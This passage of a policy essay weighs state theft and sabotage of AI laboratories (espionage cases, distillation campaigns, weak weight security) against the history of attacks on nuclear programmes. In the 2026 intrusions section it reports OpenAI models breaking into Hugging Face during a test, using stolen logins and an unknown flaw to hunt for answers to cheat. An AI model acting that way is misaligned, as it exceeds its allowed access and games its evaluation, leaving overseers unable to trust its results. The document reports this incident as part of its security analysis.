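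The number of chips also limits what a thief can do with a perfect copy of a model. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies. That matters a great deal if the advantage comes from running a million AI researchers at once, but little for writing a few reports. Anthropic argues that even copying a model through its answers requires advanced chips when done on a large scale, and it cites this in favour of the export controls it has long supported.

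Export controls may therefore weaken China's reason to prefer theft to sabotage, because they make stolen models less useful to it. The controls could still be worthwhile, since they also slow China's own AI work. But anyone who relies on Mueller's fast-follower argument to expect peace should want China to have enough chips to be a fast follower.

Theft also doesn't help a government that fears an AI nobody controls, and it can lead to sabotage. Spies who get into a laboratory to copy files may also be able to damage them, and a thief with a working copy of a model has less to lose if the original is destroyed.

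### Attempts on OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach is well established, but outsiders have little evidence of who was responsible beyond the executives' belief.

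In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described deceptive emails sent to fewer than ten AI specialists in companies, universities and government, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint did not confidently attribute the emails to any government. That October, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected was based in China had sent similar emails to its employees, and that its defences had kept them out of company inboxes.

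### The Google engineer

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, provides far better evidence because a court examined it. Prosecutors showed that Ding moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. A document he circulated for Zhisuan mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it seem that he was at the office.

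A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the thefts benefited the People's Republic of China. But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in China, but only after the period the espionage charges covered.

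Ding was sentenced on 1 September to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against what remains of the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

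In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department says that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

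The case is strong evidence of theft but weak evidence of a plan by the Chinese state. It concerned knowledge of how to build and run AI data centres, which probably stays useful longer than the weights of any one model.

### Taiwan's chip industry

China has a reason to spy on Taiwan's chip makers, because export controls stop it from buying many of the advanced chips made there. Proofpoint reported in July 2025 that three groups it considered aligned with the Chinese state had sent phishing emails to companies across Taiwan's chip industry that spring. One group targeted investment analysts who study the industry. This is evidence of a sustained effort, but not of what the spies obtained.

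Some people who steal AI-related technology are trying to win a contract rather than working for a strategic rival of the victim. The most prominent theft case in Taiwan involves a Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, which sells equipment to TSMC, the maker of most of the world's best AI chips. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's two-nanometre manufacturing process, then its most advanced. One of the three had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, and prosecutors later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary too.

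### Copying models by questioning them

American companies complain most about distillation, which requires no break-in. A developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train rival models this way. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and it says that Chinese laboratories therefore get access through resellers who run thousands of accounts under false names, some of them with stolen payment cards or login details.

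In early 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that had just released a strong and cheap model, might have copied from it. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). That month, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of copying. The White House took up the complaint in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and in late September OpenAI accused Moonshot of copying widely (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

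The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories based in China. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average. An exchange is one prompt and Claude's answer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) relays the figures for Zhipu and Xiaomi.

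| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

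By these figures, DeepSeek was copying more than three times as fast as Moonshot, although the two-week count may have covered DeepSeek's busiest period. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, through more than 25,000 accounts, between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it passed on almost 300,000 questions. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, unknowingly sent surveillance records to an American company this way. A theft can therefore give the victim intelligence about the thief, which is another reason to watch for a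 while before cutting off access.

These accusations are open to question. Anthropic and OpenAI sell products that compete with the models they complain about, and Anthropic uses the complaints to argue for restrictions on its competitors' chips. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using its own records, including details that it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and outsiders can't check most of this. But on 8 September three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, named six Chinese companies, five of which Anthropic had also accused in 2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies described Beijing's role carefully. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean that the government ordered them.

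China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but it defended distillation more than it denied it. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models themselves. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected to security agencies interfering in ordinary commerce. In an interview for the state newspaper Global Times, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

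The complaint of double standards has some merit. Writers and artists accuse the same American companies of training on their work without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes. The comparison with Chinese models is weaker, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. American companies don't need false accounts to study those models, which may also partly explain why there are so few reports of Americans stealing Chinese AI.

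A rival that copies a model by distillation obtains only a sample of what the model writes, and has to train its own model to imitate it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, therefore goes too far when he says that China is "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, with large gains in skills the copier has not worked on itself, and much of the activity as fairly harmless data processing. Distillation also works only on models that the public can use. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it kept from general release.

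Anthropic announced in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99 per cent. If the reduction lasts, it will be a useful test of the fast-follower strategy. Chinese laboratories may do more of their own research, or pay more for the same data. But the Chinese state might also decide that stealing the weights themselves is worth the effort now that copying is harder.

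### What China accuses America of

Chinese accounts of American attacks are fewer and usually less detailed, and no public one shows an American agency stealing a Chinese AI model. In December 2024 China's national cybersecurity response centre said it had dealt with two attacks that it suspected American intelligence had carried out to steal commercial secrets. One was on an institute that designs advanced materials, and the other was on a large company working in smart energy and digital information. The centre didn't name either victim, so outsiders couldn't confirm the thefts.

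DeepSeek restricted new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media, citing a Chinese security company, reported that attempts to break into accounts came from internet addresses in the United States. But hackers anywhere can rent or hijack American computers, so the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible. The attacks came the week DeepSeek's app became famous worldwide, and that fame would have attracted criminals and pranksters as well as spies.

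The best evidence against the United States is older and comes from its own files. In 2014, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the National Security Agency had broken into servers at the headquarters of the telecommunications company Huawei and obtained source code for its products. Huawei was not an AI company then, but it now designs some of the most important Chinese AI chips. The United States would presumably be at least as curious about those chips as it was about the network equipment it broke in to understand. The evidence for this intrusion is stronger than most of the public evidence for Chinese ones, simply because few people have leaked China's files.

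### Intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected a break-in so skilful that it suspected the AI agent responsible came from a leading laboratory. The Associated Press' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, during a test of their abilities, had used stolen login details and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for secret information that would help them cheat in the test. No rival was behind the break-in, and Hugging Face accepted that OpenAI meant no harm.

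The two companies settled the matter between themselves within days. If the models had instead got into a Chinese laboratory's servers, its engineers would have found a skilled American intrusion and had little reason to believe it was an accident.

A Russian operation that Anthropic uncovered is more typical. Hackers whom the company links to a known Russian espionage group used Claude to break into Ukrainian and European government bodies, and also targeted drone manufacturers and their suppliers. They stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The operation took place between December 2025 and August 2026, and in September Russia began bombing Ukrainian data centres. A state at war evidently has uses for both theft and destruction. Russia could copy the drone software and use it in its own drones, but it had little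 to gain from preserving a building that kept Ukraine's internet running.

### How well laboratories protect their models

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. A laboratory reaches a level when it can probably stop the attackers at that level.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
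| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services on a routine operation | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level was not yet attainable and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

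Two and a half years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were still at level 3 or slightly below, according to two people who knew of the security assessments. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* relays their account from a Financial Times report of December 2026. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises the same report as placing both companies below level 3. Anthropic acknowledged that it must invest more in defending against advanced state attackers, while OpenAI pointed to its many layers of protection. Stricter controls would cost money and slow research, and neither company wants to slow down while racing the other.

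RAND's levels may also be a less reliable guide to security than they were. RAND defined them by how many people and how much money an attacker has, but Anthropic reports that AI now lets lone hackers run campaigns that would recently have needed many specialists. Defences that would have stopped a million-dollar operation in 2024 may therefore fail against a much cheaper one today, although defenders can use AI too.

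On this evidence, a determined state could probably steal the weights of a leading American model, but no government or laboratory has publicly shown that one has. Someone did leak the weights of Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, after Meta had shared them with researchers. A state may have stolen weights without anyone noticing, or the victim may know and be keeping quiet. China's intelligence services may also not have tried very hard, because a stolen model soon becomes outdated and Chinese companies were getting much of what they wanted by asking Claude questions. The experts who ranked needs for *AI Security Priorities* ranked clear government policies to deter state theft or sabotage as the most important, and included tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights in their top ten.

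### Why so little sabotage is known

The clearest public case of someone damaging an AI training project from inside involves an intern, not a foreign state or a competing company. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's models. It denied rumours that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products were unharmed. It then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. A few weeks later, a paper with Tian as lead author, based on work done at ByteDance, won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

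A few other incidents resemble sabotage by a rival. The attacks on DeepSeek disrupted its service. Anarchists who damaged Berlin's energy supply cited the electricity consumption of technologies including AI, according to Computer Weekly, but they were not trying to help a competitor. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia over whether its H20 chips could be secretly tracked or disabled. Nvidia denied it, and the regulator published no proof, so the episode is better evidence of Chinese fears than of American sabotage.

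The US government has openly recommended a defence close to sabotage. The three agencies that issued the September warning suggested that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, without telling them. A Chinese laboratory that trained on those answers would get a worse model and might not know why. The Next Web has raised the concern that innocent customers would receive worse answers by mistake. The Chinese government might see this as an American security agency encouraging the corruption of Chinese training data.

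Apart from that, the public record contains no confirmed case of a state secretly sabotaging a rival's AI training, compared with dozens of alleged thefts. But theft is much easier to discover. Stolen knowledge has to be used somewhere, so it may turn up in a start-up's pitch or a competitor's product. Copying a model by querying it many times leaves millions of entries in the victim's records. A sabotaged training run can look like an accident, as the centrifuge failures that Stuxnet caused in Iran did at first.

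A company that finds sabotage may prefer to say nothing, since disclosure would worry customers and investors and show the saboteur what had worked. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, even though it was only a theft from a discussion forum. ByteDance commented on its intern after exaggerated rumours had spread online. Intelligence services that detect an attack on a laboratory may also want to hide how they found out.

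This could distort the record severely. Suppose outsiders learn of one theft in five but only one act of sabotage in fifty. If they knew of 20 thefts and one act of sabotage, the actual totals would be about 100 thefts and 50 acts of sabotage. Theft would then be twice as common as sabotage, rather than twenty times as common. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Even if individual attacks are invisible, there is some evidence about the total effect of sabotage. Leading laboratories in both countries kept releasing stronger models throughout 2026, which would have been very difficult if rivals had regularly ruined their largest training runs. Sabotage that delayed a laboratory by a week or two at a time could still go undetected by outsiders, and perhaps by the laboratory itself.

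## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents for attacking a rival's AI project to hold it back. Since the 1940s governments have bombed, raided and hacked sites where they thought another country was working towards nuclear weapons. They planned many other attacks but did not carry them out. Historians can now read some of the plans and see what the targeted countries did next.

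### How often governments attacked

In 2007, the American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting every case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They count 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports that only two came in peacetime. Israel carried out both, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

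Their definition of peacetime is narrow. It excludes two attacks that Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes: an American missile attack on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993, two years after the Gulf War, and an American and British bombing campaign in 1998 that hit a plant with machine tools for centrifuges. Even with these, there were only four attacks outside full-scale war in 65 years.

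Attacks during wars tended to achieve less. In 1942 British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs in a raid in November 1943, which set back production by a few months. In 1991 American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and some sites escaped because the planners didn't know they existed or where they were.

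*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) uses statistical analysis of cases up to 2000 to find out which nuclear programmes attract attacks. A state was more likely to attack a programme, or seriously consider it, if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past fighting is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether past fighting explains the attacks.

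Fuhrmann and Kreps used these results in 2012 to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, after the two countries had fired on each other's territory in April and October 2024. The attack therefore counts more against their forecast than against the theory that states are more likely to attack countries they have already fought.

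The 2009 version of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. But it covers only targets without nuclear weapons, whose retaliation an attacker could probably survive. It also had so few attacks to study that it could easily have missed a real deterrent effect. Fuhrmann's own survey includes several governments that dropped plans to attack because of the likely consequences.

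### Attacks that leaders considered and dropped

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some Americans wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, thought a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic bombs before that state became a threat. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated starting a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

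The United States had practical reasons not to attack the Soviet nuclear programme. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and around 50 in 1948, and it had poor information about where the Soviet nuclear plants were. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing it to surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe. Officials also had moral objections, and NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Officials also believed they had time, as American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. It repeated this estimate in September 1949, about three weeks after the first Soviet test.

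Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. That finding fits this case badly, since the country with the monopoly did not fight to keep it. But a monopoly on a few dozen bombs that might not win a war is much weaker than the one Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

The American government came closer to attacking China. John F. Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s, and once wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed this as talk, but declassified documents contradict him (National Security Archive, 2001). *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, by two analysts at the Archive, a research institute (Burr and Richelson, 2000), shows that officials worked on three kinds of attack.

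The first option the United States considered against China's nuclear programme was a joint operation with the Soviet Union. A Pentagon paper of June 1963 proposed starting with political persuasion and ending, if necessary, with American and Soviet air strikes. In July President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to ask whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and argued that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained.

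Officials then considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan, whose leaders were eager. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou in northern China without being shot down. The failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier had made him wary of plans based on hope. The military chiefs also prepared a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested considering nuclear weapons instead. Nobody seems to have pursued the suggestion.

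While this planning went on, Robert Johnson, a State Department official, concluded in a 1963 study that a few Chinese nuclear weapons would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. He thought China would be unlikely to use the weapons unless it was under serious attack, and he warned of heavy political costs if the United States acted without the Soviet Union. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits the study with an immediate effect on policy, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received it well. But the headline overstates the study's influence, since Kennedy probably never saw it and Bundy still favoured force after reading the arguments against it. Soviet refusal to cooperate and the 1964 election were also reasons not to attack, and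 China tested its bomb that October.

An attack might well have gone wrong. American analysts assumed that China was making a plutonium bomb and suspected that Baotou had a plutonium reactor, but the bomb used enriched uranium from another site, Lanzhou. Baotou made a material used in enrichment, so bombing it might have caused some delay, though not by cutting off plutonium as the planners intended.

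Johnson's argument resembles Fearon's about AGI, but in 1963 American superiority was large and secure. A government that fears superintelligence expects to lose its ability to retaliate, so it could accept Johnson's reasoning about China and still want to attack.

Most of the other abandoned plans in Fuhrmann's survey failed for lack of a partner or because of what might follow.

| Possible attacker | Target | When | What stood in the way |
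|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | 1970s | The United States would not help |
| India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | 1982 to 1987 | Fear of international condemnation, among other things |
| United States | North Korea's nuclear sites | 1994 | The likely military costs, and then a diplomatic deal |
| United States | Syria's reactor | 2007 | George W. Bush expected "severe blowback" |

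India's Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for a raid, but the government called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks an attack would probably have led to war with Pakistan.

The cases most relevant to China and the United States are those in which the target already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not attack. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, during the 1991 Gulf War, but none landed near it.

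### The reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981. France had supplied it for peaceful research, and it was under international safeguards, but the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would have used it to produce several bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France then refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further, and Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Supporters of preventive attacks therefore often cite Osirak as their best example.

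Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid on Osiraq delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources that became available later, found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a new, covert weapons programme. Iraq had to use a slower and more difficult method and ran the programme very inefficiently, but it was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons a decade later, when the Gulf War interrupted the work. Carpenter and Grufman, in their summary of the article, quote the judgement that the main consequence of the attack was an intensified Iraqi effort.

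So the raid made Iraq less likely to succeed if it tried to build a bomb, but more likely to try. The chance that a country has a bomb after ten years is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iraq had a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt and a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, or 18 per cent overall. If the raid halved the chance of success to 30 per cent but raised the chance of an attempt to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 27 per cent, and Israel would be worse off even though the raid had destroyed its target.

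It is harder to prove that Iraq would not have started a weapons programme without the 1981 raid. Saddam Hussein had other reasons to want a bomb, including the war with Iran, which had begun the year before. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is strongest for the change after 1981, from a loosely organised effort to a determined and secret one.

The attack on Syria had fewer complications. According to Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*, a plain, undefended building near the Euphrates had appeared in satellite images for years but caused little concern, because it had no suspicious traffic and was surrounded by debris. In March 2007 Israeli intelligence copied files from the laptop of the head of Syria's atomic energy agency. The files showed, according to the book, that the building concealed a copy of a North Korean reactor. Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it had started operating.

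After Israel's raid, Syria bulldozed the ruins of the reactor, apparently to hide the evidence from inspectors. It is not known to have built another, and few governments condemned the attack. The raid is probably the clearest success for a preventive attack on a nuclear programme. But Syria depended on North Korea for the reactor and had put its main effort into one building. Its civil war, which began less than four years later, would have made a second attempt difficult whatever Israel had done.

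### Stuxnet, and why cyberattacks seldom do lasting damage

Hendrycks and colleagues compare hidden sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, a worm that attacked the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Centrifuges spin at a carefully controlled speed. The worm reached the computers that controlled their motors, made the centrifuges spin much too fast, and some weeks later slowed them almost to a standstill, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Almost all experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility.

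The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated that the Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. American officials later claimed a delay of 18 months to two years. But Iran replaced the broken machines within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, which is hard to reconcile with a delay that long. Iran might have produced more still without the attack, so Stuxnet probably caused some delay, but it was much shorter than the worm's reputation suggests.

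Stuxnet also lost its secrecy after it spread to computers outside Natanz and a security company in Belarus discovered it in 2010. Researchers around the world then analysed the code, and Iran learned what it had to defend against.

Other cyberattacks have achieved less. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026), a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, argues that people have long called cyberweapons strategic, meaning that their effects are broad and lasting. But governments have almost always used them tactically, for local and brief effects. Sulmeyer gives three reasons: attackers can't predict the effects with confidence, complex secrecy rules get in the way, and few governments can assemble enough experts to run many sophisticated attacks.

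Sulmeyer expects AI to ease all three limits, especially the shortage of experts, because AI agents can do some of the experts' work. Sulmeyer thinks this shortage has been the greatest obstacle to strategic effects.

Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled team needs a year to prepare one act of sabotage that delays a laboratory by three weeks. That is 6 per cent of the year, less than the laboratory might lose to ordinary technical trouble. If AI agents supplied enough extra expertise for the same team to carry out ten such attacks in a year, the laboratory could lose 30 weeks, more than half the year. But if each attack had an independent one-in-five chance of discovery, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about 11 per cent. A state could use AI to turn hidden sabotage into a serious obstacle, but it would probably have to expect retaliation.

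It is less obvious how AI helps attackers predict the effects of a cyberattack. The builders of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on the same type of centrifuge it was meant to damage. A country with its own AI industry could more easily rehearse an attack on a rival's AI systems, because it already trains models on large clusters of chips, but it would still need to know how the rival's software differed from its own. Laboratories can also use AI for defence, to search their code for flaws and notice odd behaviour during training.

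### The attacks on Iran

Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at only a few months, according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). The White House called the press account of the assessment "flat-out wrong".

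Later American estimates were somewhat longer. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by the Miami Herald, cites intelligence sources who said Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the attacks and nine months to a year afterwards. Two air forces had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, which by these estimates added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

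These figures are estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not predictions of when it will have one. Iran denies wanting a bomb. The extra six months are useful mainly as warning time, if someone notices that Iran has started.

The war that began in February 2026 had not lengthened the American estimate by early May. One reason is that American forces concentrated on conventional military targets, although Israel hit several nuclear sites. Another is that few important nuclear targets remained that aircraft could easily destroy. The war also led Iran to choke off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. The attackers had other aims as well, but the war did great damage without measurably delaying Iran's nuclear programme.

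Uranium is the main thing the bombing left behind. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons and would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) explains that most of it is in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, which Iran could move without heavy equipment. Satellite images from 9 June 2025, four days before the first attack, show a truck taking 18 containers, which probably held some of this uranium, into a tunnel at Isfahan. The Korea Herald's *Grossi* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Associated Press that most of the stock was likely still at Isfahan, and that the agency believes about 200 kilograms are in the tunnels. The Institute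 for Science and International Security estimates that up to 287 kilograms are buried at Isfahan.

The United States and Israel damaged the Iranian nuclear plants they knew about, but lost most of their ability to monitor what remained. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. It had told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. In a confidential report of November 2026, the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

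Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for more than forty years, told Arutz Sheva in November that the damage might delay Iran's nuclear programme by only two or three years. He said Iran still had all the people and knowledge it needed and most of the equipment (Israel National News, *The threat from Isfahan*). His estimate is probably longer than the American one because it covers rebuilding a whole programme, whereas Iran could try to make a single bomb from its existing uranium.

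Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, said that knowledge can't be bombed "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Practical skill in making a device work may have been lost with the scientists, even if their written instructions survive, so Albright thinks the killings made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would function. The American intelligence estimates may therefore understate the damage. They may also leave out the effect of destroying Iran's air defences, which Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has stressed. A country that can't protect its sites has to expect another attack if it rushes to build a bomb.

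### How far the comparison with AI holds

Attackers have damaged nuclear sites only in countries that lacked nuclear weapons at the time. The record is therefore a better guide to attacks on countries such as the United Arab Emirates than to attacks between China and the United States.

China also fits the profile of a target better than the United States does, because governments have mostly worried about autocracies getting the bomb. But that pattern reflects whom past attackers feared, and Chinese leaders may not find it very reassuring that an American laboratory with superintelligence would be in a democracy.

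AI projects are also more spread out than the nuclear programmes that attackers stopped most successfully. Iraq and Syria each had one main site. According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, Iran probably learned from the attacks on them and scattered its facilities, which made an attack less promising. A reactor has few uses and is hard to replace, whereas a laboratory that loses a data centre may be able to rent computing from another company, at least if its government gives it priority. The largest training runs still need many of the best chips close together, so an attacker could delay the most ambitious projects more easily than AI work in general. Expertise is also harder to destroy, because several competing companies in each country employ people who know how to train a leading model.

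A modest delay can matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme. Six months made little difference to whether Iran could eventually build a bomb, but an attack that set the leading AI laboratory back six months might put its rival ahead. How much the rival would gain depends on whether Hendrycks or Fearon is right about how much advantage a lead gives.

An attacker that wants to stop a rival for good has to keep attacking. Iran began enriching uranium at Natanz in 2006 and has no known bomb twenty years later, after sabotage, assassinations, sanctions, negotiations and two bombing campaigns. No single attack explains this, and Iran's own decisions probably explain part of it. Israel and the United States could keep attacking because Iran could not do the same to them. China and the United States would not be able to attack each other as freely.

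Timing is a particular difficulty for MAIM. The peacetime attacks that caused some delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker's legal case was weakest. Israel hit the Syrian reactor before it started up, while the attacks on Iran came after it had accumulated and apparently hidden its uranium. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, states would wait until a recursion begins, which spares harmless work. But states that waited to attack nuclear programmes could reach less of what mattered.

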